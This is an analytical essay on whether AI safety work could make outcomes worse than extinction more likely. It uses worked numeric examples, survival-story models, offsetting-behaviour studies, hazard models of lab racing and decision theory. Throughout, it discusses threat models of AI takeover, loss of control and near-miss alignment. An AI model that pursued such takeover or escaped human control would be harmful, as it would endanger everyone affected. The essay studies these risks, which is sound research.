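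The formula also works for the running example if P is the chance of avoiding extinction and K is the average value of all the other futures, including those worse than extinction. The intervention raises P from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers K slightly, from 0.582 to 0.581. The existential impact is 0.0582 and the trajectory impact is −0.0004, which add up to the gain of about 0.058.

The intervention doesn't make any existing future worse, but K falls slightly because the futures it rescues are worth 0.578 on average, a little less than those that would have avoided extinction anyway. If all 10 points went to flawed survival, the existential impact would be the same but the trajectory impact would be −0.038, leaving a gain of only 0.02. So a negative trajectory impact can mean that an action damages futures, as the world government does, or that it adds below-average ones.

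### Whether futures are either excellent or worthless

Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Forethought defines a strict version of this condition, called Dichotomy, in which nearly all futures have either close to zero value or some very high value, and no action can give them any other value. If Dichotomy were true, flawed survival would be very rare or worth almost nothing, and people could concentrate on P.

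One argument for Dichotomy is that decent civilisations may keep improving until they are close to ideal, so one good enough to achieve 1 percent of the possible value would go on to achieve 90 percent. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could refuse to hear the arguments.

One version of this argument is that people eventually run out of things they want for themselves, so in an extremely rich future even a weak wish to do good could direct most spending. But if many people want to be the richest person alive, their competition could use up any amount of resources. People's moral projects can also be mistaken. For example, believers might fill the galaxy with temples. The reader who doubted that an AGI's values would stay fixed also suggested that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than promote a fixed cause, would come to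 agree as they shared information. Agreement might make their futures similar, but it wouldn't guarantee that those futures were good.

Dichotomy might also hold if value levels off early. Few people would trade a restored Earth, where a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives, for a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 percent chance of something even better. If that world is already close to the best possible, most surviving civilisations might get close too.

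This argument has a problem with very bad futures. A paradise with ten times as many people may not seem ten times better, but a hell with ten times as many victims does seem roughly ten times worse. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, a future that used all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach to produce suffering would have a k of more than 10²². Forethought points out that human survival would then be bad on average if the chance of such a future were greater than about 1 in 10²². Limiting badness too would avoid this conclusion, but Forethought finds such a limit very implausible.

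The same reader objected that the far future is unlikely to contain many lives that aren't worth living, because anyone living one could end it. The reader made an exception for suffering that somebody creates as a threat. But a farm animal can't choose to die, and neither can a program whose owner hasn't given it the option.

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may be so good that almost everything else is worthless by comparison. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may work the same way. Forethought is agnostic about the premise but denies that Dichotomy follows from it, because different groups may divide up space. If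 groups with 30 percent of the resources use them in the best way and the others waste theirs, the future has about 30 percent of its potential value.

The same reader drew the opposite conclusion from this point. If thousands of groups divide up space, their differences should average out, and the total will be predictable and hard to influence. Surviving until the division would then matter most. This is a good reply if nobody can influence which values are common among the settlers, but changing that mix would change the average.

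Others defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which a single counterexample can't refute. Governments that disagree about the ideal future can still agree not to end the world. One defender also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably make the future worse would destroy more than 90 percent of its value. Preventing them would already count as preventing existential catastrophe, so much of Maxipok would still hold in practice. However, nobody in the discussion had evidence for the 90 percent figure.

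If flawed survival can be worth anything between 0 and 1, improving it may be as valuable as preventing extinction. In the running example, flawed survival has a 30 percent probability before the intervention, so raising its value from 0.2 to 0.4 would add 0.06 to the average, slightly more than the intervention does.

### Whether preventing extinction is good on average

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that the future is good enough in expectation for preventing extinction to do more good than harm. They expect future people to want, on average, much of what people today would want after careful reflection, and to have the technology to achieve it. They also think survival could be good even in the view of someone who cares mainly about reducing suffering, because humans might relieve suffering elsewhere in the universe.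 They add that if humans died out, other beings might settle space and do worse.

DiGiovanni replies that survival isn't clearly good, so people with long-term goals should prefer to reduce s-risks or improve the future's direction. DiGiovanni firmly opposes trying to make extinction more likely, which would betray people with other values and could cause other disasters.

Much of their disagreement is about ethics. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. DiGiovanni objects that, on this assumption, a world where everyone is extremely happy and nobody suffers would be worse than a world full of people in agony, provided that the second world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Counting suffering ten times as heavily as happiness doesn't help, since the second world would just need more of these barely happy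 people. To avoid this, DiGiovanni suggests that no amount of happiness can outweigh the worst suffering. On that view, no finite k is large enough, and nearly any large future is worse than extinction. DiGiovanni admits that every theory of this kind has some implication that is hard to accept.

Other philosophers value things besides welfare. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes recent arguments that the existence of humanity has a value of its own. That value would be a reason to prefer survival even if happiness and suffering roughly cancelled out.

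Researchers also disagree about a factual question, the motives of future people. One of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimates assumes that future agents will put 40 times as much effort into goals that people today would endorse on reflection as into directly opposed ones. DiGiovanni puts the ratio at 10 to 1 at most, which is enough to reverse their conclusion that humans would relieve more suffering in space than they caused. Both ratios are guesses. DiGiovanni adds that a good world may need many things to go right at once, while pain alone is enough to make a world terrible. In that case, most futures that fall short of the ideal could contain a lot of suffering and little to make up for it.

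An anonymous member of Pilz and Bergman's team disagreed, based on the most extreme futures. They argued that an AI that deliberately creates as much value as possible would produce far more than a civilisation that creates value or suffering by accident. They found it hard to imagine anyone building an AI to create as much suffering as possible, and concluded that the best futures probably outweigh the worst. This argument is weaker for someone who thinks the same resources can produce much more suffering than happiness, or who gives suffering more weight.

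The answer also depends on what happens if humans die out. Let p be the chance that other beings then settle space, and let x be how many times as bad their settlement would be as a human one. DiGiovanni shows that even if human settlement would be bad, preventing extinction still helps when x is greater than 1/p. If p is 25 percent, their settlement must be more than four times as bad.

This matters for AI because an AI that killed everyone could settle space itself. That would put p close to 1, so prevention would help even if the AI were only slightly worse than humans. But DiGiovanni tentatively thinks such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz limited the strongest statement of their conclusion to causes of extinction other than AI, so their article doesn't settle the question for AI. The cause of extinction also affects the comparison because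 a pandemic would leave wild animals alive, whereas an AI that used up all the Earth's resources would not.

Pilz and colleagues agreed to argue against Brauner and Grosse-Holz before doing much research, but ended up fairly sympathetic to their view. One team member was 85 percent confident that preventing extinction is good on average, another 50 percent, and a third 55 percent, assuming classical utilitarianism. An anonymous member was 95 percent confident for extinction caused by AI and 75 percent for other causes.

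Bergman's answer was 30 percent for a hypothetical button that only lowers the risk of extinction, and 75 percent for the real work done to lower it, mostly because Bergman thinks AI alignment also reduces s-risks. The gap between these answers is a good reason to judge actual projects instead of "preventing extinction" in general. But the higher figure depends on alignment work making the worst outcomes less likely overall, which is true only if v, the chance that a replacement future is worse than extinction, is lower than u, the chance that the averted takeover would have been worse than extinction.

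### How the way humanity survives affects the result

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) describes four ways humanity could survive AI for thousands of years. Scientific barriers could stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI, or humanity could ban it. If people do build it, its goals could lead it to spare humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy them. "Survival" here includes worlds that AI governs, as long as people still run much of their own lives. The four stories lead to different kinds of future, so the mix of futures an intervention could lead to depends on which stories it makes more likely.

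**Scientific barriers**, if they exist, protect people whatever anyone does. They raise the baseline chance of survival but don't count toward an intervention's destination shares.

**A ban** prevents near-miss AI while it holds, because nobody builds a system powerful enough. It also keeps a dictator from using AGI to enforce their regime forever. Its drawbacks are mostly political. Cappelen and colleagues note that leaders might ban AI because it threatens their own position, and use the ban to entrench themselves. A permanent ban might also rule out much of what a good future could contain. A ban also has to last, and none of the accidents they discuss, such as the Hindenburg disaster, has held back a technology for a thousand years. If the ban collapses, near misses become possible again, although researchers may have learned to avoid them by then.

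**Goals that spare humanity.** People could survive even if an AI didn't share human values. It might care only about mathematics, fly off into space, or rule the Earth and leave people in something like a wildlife refuge. These futures would mostly be flawed survival, since humanity would keep only a small part of what it could have had. But an AI that isn't trying to give anybody a good life is also less likely to fill the universe with miserable creatures by mistake. Compared with aiming for such an AI, aiming for full alignment therefore offers a larger share of good futures but also more near misses. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the AI's indifference would last, because companies would resume developing AI that was more useful to them.

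**Detection and disabling.** People stay in charge, so the quality of the future depends on which people are in charge. Small risks also add up over time. If the chance of failing to stop a dangerous system is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand years is 63 percent.

In replies to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept a fifth story, in which many powerful AIs coexist and only some are aligned. Suppose 30 percent are aligned and they all bargain peacefully. People might then get about 30 percent of the resources for certain, instead of the 30 percent chance of everything they would have with a single AI that is 30 percent likely to be aligned. The average is the same if value is proportional to resources, but the group leads to flawed survival instead of either a good future or extinction. The group would be less attractive if the AIs fought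 or the aligned ones were at a disadvantage.

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) objected that the original model leaves out futures in which people survive with very low welfare. Cappelen and colleagues concede this but think such futures are less likely than extinction, because an AI that competed with people for resources until they could barely live would probably keep going until they died. They also find it hard to see how people who control AI could end up badly off. This overlooks the possibility that a few people control the AI and everyone else has no say. Their argument also covers only human welfare, not the welfare of animals or digital minds.

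To estimate the chance of survival, they treat the four stories as layers of protection and estimate the chance that each works if the earlier ones have failed. One of their imaginary forecasters gives scientific barriers a 10 percent chance of working, a ban 20 percent, goals that spare humanity 50 percent, and detection 40 percent. The table shows what happens if a campaign raises the ban's chance to 30 percent.

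| What happens | Before the campaign | After the campaign | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific barriers | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Ban | 18% | 27% | +9 |
| AI goals spare humanity | 36% | 31.5% | −4.5 |
| Detection and disabling | 14.4% | 12.6% | −1.8 |
| Humanity doesn't survive | 21.6% | 18.9% | −2.7 |

Only 2.7 of the 9 points that the ban gains come from futures in which humanity would have been lost, and the other 6.3 come from futures in which people would have survived alongside powerful AI. If losing humanity has a value of 0, the campaign raises the average value only if futures under a ban are more than 70 percent as good as futures in which people survive alongside powerful AI (6.3/9 = 0.7).

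These percentages are only illustrations. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that someone with no idea how well each layer works should put the chance of doom higher than it first seems, because of how the layers relate to one another. Grossi also distinguishes risk from uncertainty, where people lack a sound basis for any probability.

Suppose every future under the ban is flawed survival worth 0.2, and the surviving futures it replaces are worth 0.58 on average, as in the running example. The campaign then adds 0.018 to the average value of all outcomes and subtracts about 0.037. Because the average falls, the campaign can't stochastically dominate doing nothing at any order, even if it makes outcomes worse than extinction less likely.

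## Checking whether protection leads to larger failures

Safety measures can make failures rarer but worse. Economists have studied this problem in people who pay to prevent accidents, in drivers of safer cars and in company owners who can't lose more than they invested. In a related argument, three philosophers argue that AI safety measures only postpone a failure until AI is powerful enough to do more damage.

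### Paying to make a loss less likely

Suppose someone has 100 and faces a 50 percent chance of losing 50. They can pay 10 in advance to cut that chance to 25 percent.

| | Without the payment | With the payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If no loss occurs | 100 (50% chance) | 90 (75% chance) |
| If the loss occurs | 50 (50% chance) | 40 (25% chance) |
| Average | 75 | 77.5 |

The payment raises the average but lowers the worst case from 50 to 40, because an unlucky person pays and still suffers the loss. Economists call such spending self-protection and usually trace the idea to a 1972 article by Ehrlich and Becker. Insurance also costs money in advance, but it pays out when the loss occurs, so it improves the worst case.

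Whether a cautious person should pay depends on how cautious they are, which economists often measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. If the coefficient is 3, the utility of wealth w is proportional to −1/w². If it is 4, utility is proportional to −1/w³, which gives more weight to ending up poor. Someone with a coefficient of 3 would narrowly accept the offer, because the gamble is worth as much to them as a certain 63.4 if they pay and 63.2 if they don't. Someone with a coefficient of 4 would refuse, because the figures are 58.7 and 60.6.

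*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that more risk-averse people spend more on making a loss smaller, but not necessarily on making it less likely. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) explains why with an example in which someone with 200 can pay 30 to cut the chance of losing 100 from 65 to 35 percent. Paying leaves the average at 135 and the variance unchanged, but it lowers the worst final wealth from 100 to 70. The two cumulative distributions cross twice, so neither option has first-order dominance over the other. According to Peter, later work found that greater risk aversion does increase spending on prevention when the loss is unlikely enough to begin with.

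This applies to AI only by analogy, because self-protection costs money in every outcome, whereas the intervention in the running example makes the worst class of outcome more likely without changing the value of any class. The effect on failures is similar, though. The chance of extinction or worse falls by about a quarter, from 40.1 to 30.2 percent, while the expected loss from outcomes worse than extinction doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02. Someone who counts extinction and everything worse as a single outcome will see only the improvement.

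### How drivers respond to safer cars

Protection can also lead people to take more risks. Peltzman argued in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) that drivers did so after regulation made cars safer. A driver with a seat belt is less likely to be hurt in a crash, so has less reason to avoid one. According to *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), a research assistant estimated what the death rate would have been without seat belts and couldn't find any benefit from them.

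According to Robertson's (1977) *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman also claimed that safety regulation shifted risk from people inside cars to people outside them, and that the extra deaths outside cancelled the lives saved inside. Robertson pointed out that other researchers had found large reductions in occupant deaths.

Later studies mostly found a smaller response or none:

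- Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering improvements appeared to swamp it.
- Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.
- Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that seat belt use reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the US government's road safety agency had estimated. They found no significant support for compensating behaviour.
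- Anderson, Liang and Sabia, in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019. They linked primary seat belt laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

The wider literature is less one-sided than this list. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) judged that most earlier tests had found some offsetting behavior, but noted that those tests used aggregate data. National totals can't show whether the people who drove more recklessly were the ones with safer cars.

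*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer between 1963 and 1973, enough to leave the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have much more to gain from speed than commuters do, which may explain this full offset. If so, AI companies racing each other could be more like Formula One drivers than like commuters.

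*Alignment Backfire* (2026) applies Peltzman's idea to language models themselves, proposing that alignment measures shift risk from places where people can see it to places where they can't. This too is an analogy, since a language model doesn't take more risks because it feels safe. The people who decide when to release a model and what to let it do are more like Peltzman's drivers.

### Losses that stop at a floor

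A company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Jensen and Meckling explained in 1976 how this limit can lead them to prefer gambles. Suppose a company owes its lenders 50. A safe project would return 60 and leave 10 for the shareholders. A gamble would return either 100 or nothing, with equal probability, and leave the shareholders 50 or nothing. The shareholders prefer the gamble because it gives them 25 on average, even though its average total return is only 50, compared with 60 for the safe project. They gain at the expense of the lenders, whose average return falls from 50 to 25.

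Scoring extinction and everything worse as 0 puts a similar floor under losses. A riskier intervention than the running example might also avert 10 points of extinction but send 1 point to outcomes worse than extinction, 2 to flawed survival and 7 to good futures. With the floor, the riskier intervention raises the average score by 0.074 and the original one by 0.068, so the riskier one looks better. Without the floor, and with k at 10, the original intervention raises the average by 0.058 and the riskier one lowers it by 0.026. This is again an analogy, because Jensen and Meckling wrote about firms, and the floor here comes from a choice of scale instead of from the law.

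AI companies are in a position closer to the shareholders'. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for commercial leadership. In this model, each lab loses its stake in the industry if there is a catastrophe, and it doesn't consider losses to anyone else when making decisions. The labs would therefore make the same choices if the catastrophe were worse than extinction.

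### The argument that safety only delays failure

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be a mistake, because a fall from four feet might break a few bones, but a fall from much higher would kill her.

They think AI safety could be like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

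1. **Certain failure.** AI will have a safety failure at some point. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison.** Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. **Common decency.** We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

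The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't make AI safer. Its premises about power and harm concern averages, so a few mild failures of powerful systems wouldn't refute them. The argument doesn't apply to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't help them become more dangerous. Cappelen and colleagues call such conclusions highly implausible. They present theirs as a puzzle and ask supporters of AI safety which premise they reject.

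### Three replies and their answers

Optimists reject the premise that failure is certain, so they have to show that safety can improve faster than danger grows. Making failures less frequent would only postpone the next one and, on the argument's assumptions, make it worse. Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles. The first, "bottlenecking", is that safety depends on fallible people, rules and devices, whose reliability probably has a limit. The second, the "perfection barrier", is that near-perfect safety requires very fine control, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. The third, "equilibrium fluctuation", is that if AI itself helps with safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may fluctuate, so that its power to harm is sometimes greater.

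These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will achieve perfect safety, but imperfect safety doesn't make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 10 percent in the first year and halves every year after that, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19 percent. Failure becomes certain in the long run only if the annual risk doesn't fall fast enough.

When failure isn't certain, a safety measure can reduce the expected damage even if it makes the remaining failures worse. For example, a measure that cuts the chance of failure from 40 to 30 percent increases the expected damage only if it makes the average failure more than a third worse. In the climber's case, failure is certain with or without the chalk, so the chalk is a mistake if it increases the damage at all.

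A second group of critics, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, object to judging a policy by its first failure. Some holists think people would learn more from a serious first failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to every later climb, so it doesn't help unless people learn from the first big failure to stop climbing for good. They find that hope naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. Other holists think AI's benefits before the disaster could outweigh the disaster. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every benefit has a possible matching harm; for example, an AI that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus.

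The third kind of holist has a better case. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack larger, but you should obviously still save it. Likewise, if a large AI disaster is inevitable, preventing smaller ones before it is worthwhile. This example undermines the premise that a worse first failure means a worse world. Cappelen and colleagues classify it as an objection to the comparison premise, but in the example, saving the village does make the first attack larger.

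They answer that a final disaster isn't certain, since a superintelligent AI might ignore people as people ignore ants. They also say that AI that seems safe could attract more funding and so make the disaster happen sooner. But if the final disaster isn't certain, safety work might prevent it, which is the usual reason for doing it. They agree that the overall effect is complicated in such cases.

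Mitigators accept that AI failures will happen and want to limit the damage, like putting a net under a climber who is going to fall. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary examples, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI is about to release. But they expect mitigating a final disaster to face the same obstacles as preventing one, and some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone.

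They also worry that mitigation could make the timing of failures less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years until the failure. A failure in year 10 would then do 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the average damage is 125 units.

Some measures both prevent failures and make them less severe. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, and she could also grab them to slow her fall. Cappelen and colleagues accept that providing handles could be a great idea even though any fall would be from higher up. AI safety work could be more like handles than chalk if it also makes failures less severe.

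### Why the argument needs outcomes worse than extinction

If extinction is the greatest harm AI can do, a failure can't get any worse once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, just as a fall from 1,000 feet is no worse than one from 500 feet if both are fatal. The effect of delay then depends on which failure safety work postpones and what replaces it.

| First failure without safety work | First failure with safety work | Effect of the delay |
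| --- | --- | --- |
| Many deaths, but humanity survives | Extinction | Much worse |
| Extinction | Extinction, but later | No worse, and people live longer before it happens |
| Extinction | Worse than extinction | Worse |

The argument therefore depends on outcomes worse than extinction unless an early failure would be survivable. The survivable case matters for judging safety work in general, but when the comparison is with extinction, delay does harm only if it leads to something worse. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a footnote, where they say it isn't clear that AI has a maximum level of damage, because it could also "enslave and torture us for eternity".

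An AI's greater power at the time it fails doesn't by itself make an outcome worse than extinction more likely. An AI that kills everyone early can keep improving afterwards, so it may eventually become as powerful as one that fails later and cause as much suffering as a by-product. For the later failure to be worse, something else must differ, such as a near miss in the AI's values or a cruel ruler who controls it. The question is then again whether v, the chance that the future replacing an averted takeover is worse than extinction, exceeds u, the chance that the takeover itself is.

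### Safety knowledge in the hazard models

Three papers that Gan wrote in November 2026 treat delay quite differently. They follow AI development from the point where AI can automate the engineering behind new models to the point where it surpasses top human experts at virtually everything. They use a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which judged that this would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of control.

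Each month, the chance of catastrophe if it hasn't already happened is roughly

(danger of having the current AI + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

where e is about 2.718 and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Gan calls this monthly chance the hazard. At the baseline rate, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

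Safety knowledge keeps protecting people once researchers have it, so early research usually protects against more of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research. Under the baseline assumptions, the lab should move a larger share of customers' computing power early in the period. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent.

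In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) also considers a more drastic plan, in which a lab first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path after a delay. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that starts a year late can keep to the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent if safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet both a cap on monthly risk and a deadline. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the lab's services over five years.

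Slowing development can also add risk, because it means more months with a dangerous AI in use. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would do nothing but add risk. Late safety research might be more productive than early research, but it can't protect against hazards that have already passed.

Gan's models differ from the climber argument on both how certain a catastrophe is and how harmful it is. In the models, the danger ends when development reaches its final stage, so enough safety knowledge can prevent a catastrophe, and a catastrophe is equally bad however long it is postponed. More safety knowledge also lowers the risk at any given speed of development.

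The models can't show whether the worst outcomes become more likely, because they include only one kind of catastrophe. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month, including 0.002 percentage points from outcomes worse than extinction. A year of safety research cuts the total to 0.36 percent. If it reduces every kind of catastrophe by the same proportion, the hazard from outcomes worse than extinction falls to about 0.0007 points. If it also makes near misses more common, that hazard might rise to 0.004 points while the total stays at 0.36 percent. The models would give the same result in both cases. They also exclude cases where an AI stays under control and serves a cruel ruler, because they treat only loss of control as a catastrophe.

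### How developers respond when AI gets safer

Gan's paper on competition estimates how much of a safety gain would be lost because labs speed up. If safety research were 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent if labs kept their speed. But when AI is safer, each month of delay removes less risk, so labs have less reason to wait. They would increase the share of computing power used to make AI more capable from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the productivity improvements Gan tried, from 25 to 100 percent, 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain is lost this way.

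Even a common rule for all labs that maximised their joint payoff would allow somewhat faster development as safety improved, but it would keep the risk far lower, at about 5 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. In Gan's model, the accord can lower risk without slowing the race.

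A partial offset of this kind wouldn't necessarily make the worst outcomes more likely. If a quarter of 1 percent of catastrophes are worse than extinction, the same share the running example uses for takeovers, then a fall in total risk from 75 to 66 percent also makes those outcomes less likely, as long as the share stays the same. They would become more likely only if their share of all catastrophes rose above about 0.28 percent. That is a small increase, and we can't tell from Gan's model whether it would happen.

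Other models suggest that the response depends on whom a policy helps or restricts. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide computing power between safety and performance. A very large subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer can stay ahead while still devoting a lot of computing power to safety. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often makes the world less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that, in its model, suitable standards for both the creators of general-purpose AI and the companies that adapt it increase safety and performance, while weak regulation can reduce safety.

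Evidence about real decisions is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human participants in a simplified race where unsafe development was faster and paid better. Participants often chose the unsafe option at every level of personal risk, even when that risk could reach 90 percent. This shows how strong the incentive to keep up can be, but not that people take more risks when safety improves. If people race almost regardless of the danger, making AI safer may not change their speed much.

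Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn that naive safety work can backfire and recommend judging research by whether it improves the balance between safety and general capabilities. The two are hard to separate. For example, training from human feedback, which OpenAI used to align GPT-2, later became a standard part of building commercial chatbots. It probably helped companies deploy language models sooner, though nobody knows how much sooner.

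The harm such a response could do depends on which risks it brings back. Suppose developers respond to the intervention in the running example by moving faster, which cancels 30 percent of each change in the four probabilities. The gain in average value falls from 0.058 to 0.040, and outcomes worse than extinction become 0.07 points more likely instead of 0.1. Now suppose developers speed up until extinction is as likely as it was without the intervention, but outcomes worse than extinction stay 0.1 points more likely and good futures correspondingly less likely. The intervention then lowers average value by 0.011, and doing nothing dominates it.

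## Deciding when the dominance test fails

An intervention that makes the worst outcomes slightly likelier can't dominate doing nothing, so people have to weigh that harm against the gains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, orthodox decision theory advises maximising expected utility. The simplest way to do this is to treat the values on the four-class scale as utilities and compare averages. Each unit of probability that leaves extinction adds c + bd through good and flawed futures and subtracts ak through the worst class. The intervention is therefore worthwhile if

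ak < c + bd

In the running example, the right-hand side is 0.678 and a is 0.01, so the intervention breaks even at k = 67.8. A classical utilitarian who puts k near 1 should approve of it, and so should someone who puts k at 10, but someone who puts k at 100 should not. If two projects cost nothing and have the same destination shares, they have the same break-even k, even if one averts a millionth of a percentage point of extinction risk and the other averts 10 points.

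The result is very sensitive to a. In the table, the ratio of flawed to good futures stays at 39 to 60, and only the worst class's share changes.

| Share going to the worst class (a) | Break-even k |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 684 |
| 1% | 67.8 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 10% | 6.2 |
| 40% | 1.0 |

Someone who is unsure about both a and k should average the product ak instead of multiplying the two averages. Suppose bad outcomes are equally likely to be rare and mild (a is 0.1 percent and k is 1) or common and severe (a is 1.9 percent and k is 99). The averages are 1 percent and 50, which multiply to 0.5. That is less than the gain of about 0.68, so the intervention looks worthwhile. But the average of ak is 0.94, which is more than the gain. If the things that make near misses likely also make them severe, multiplying the averages will make the intervention look better than it is.

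### Tiny chances of enormous harm

There may be no sensible average for k. Suppose 90 percent of the futures in the worst class have a value of −10, 9 percent have −100, 0.9 percent have −1,000 and so on, with each step ten times as bad and a tenth as likely as the one before. Every step then adds 9 to k. With seven steps, k is 63 and the intervention in the running example is worthwhile, but an eighth step raises k to 72 and the intervention is no longer worthwhile. That eighth step consists of futures with a value of −100 million, which make up only 9 in every 100 million futures in the worst class, and nobody can estimate such a probability. If the steps never end, k is infinite and no finite gain can compensate.

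Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it lets outcomes with very low probabilities dominate decisions. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) explains that the problem carries over to uncertainty about ethics if people also handle that uncertainty by averaging across ethical views. Someone might be 90 percent confident in a view on which k is 1 and 10 percent confident in one on which k is 1,000. The average is about 101, so the view they consider unlikely determines the decision. This calculation also assumes that a good future is worth the same amount on both views, which is hard to justify.

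Fanaticism can also favour reducing extinction risk. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's calculation that if there is even a 1 percent chance of a future with 10⁵² lives, an extremely small reduction in existential risk is worth more than a hundred billion times a billion lives. If both infinitely good and infinitely bad futures are possible, the average is undefined, so averages cannot be used to choose between options.

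One option is to limit how good or bad a future can be. The standard axioms of expected utility theory allow this because they require people to maximise the average of some utility function, which can level off, rather than average value itself. But as Tarsney points out, this freedom means the axioms put almost no constraints on how much risk to take. They don't even require someone to prefer a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51 percent chance of saving 10.

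The traditional argument for maximising expected value is that it almost certainly works out best over a long series of independent gambles. Tarsney reports a general consensus that this argument fails, partly because nobody faces an infinite series. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao offers a new version, arguing that all but the most risk-averse people would want the option with the highest expected value chosen consistently over a larger series of decisions. This works well for a charity that pays for thousands of separate operations, but less well for AI alignment. A thousand alignment projects all affect the same future, so if that future is worse than extinction, there are no others to make up for it.

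### Giving worse outcomes extra weight

In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak argues that climate policy should give more weight to worse possible consequences but still some weight to better ones. Her general theory, risk-weighted expected utility, lets people care about how an outcome ranks among the possibilities as well as how likely it is.

Ordinary expected utility weights each step up the ladder of outcomes by the probability of getting at least that far. Buchak's theory first puts that probability through a risk function r, which rises from 0 to 1:

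risk-weighted value = −k + r(P₁) × k + r(P₂) × d + r(P₃) × (1 − d)

Here P₁ is the chance of extinction or better, P₂ the chance of flawed survival or better, and P₃ the chance of a good future. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², a 50 percent chance of a better outcome counts as only 25 percent, so the person is cautious and would prefer 26 happy lives for certain to an even chance of 100 or none.

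With r(p) = p², the running example changes as follows:

| Step | Change in probability | Change in squared probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction or better | −0.001 | −0.0020 |
| Flawed survival or better | +0.099 | +0.1284 |
| Good future | +0.060 | +0.0395 |

Squaring doubles the weight of the small loss in the worst futures and cuts the gain in good futures by about a third. The break-even k falls from 67.8 to about 28.7. At k = 10 the intervention is worthwhile under both rules. At k = 40 the rules lead to opposite decisions, because the intervention raises the average value by 0.028 but lowers the risk-weighted value by 0.023.

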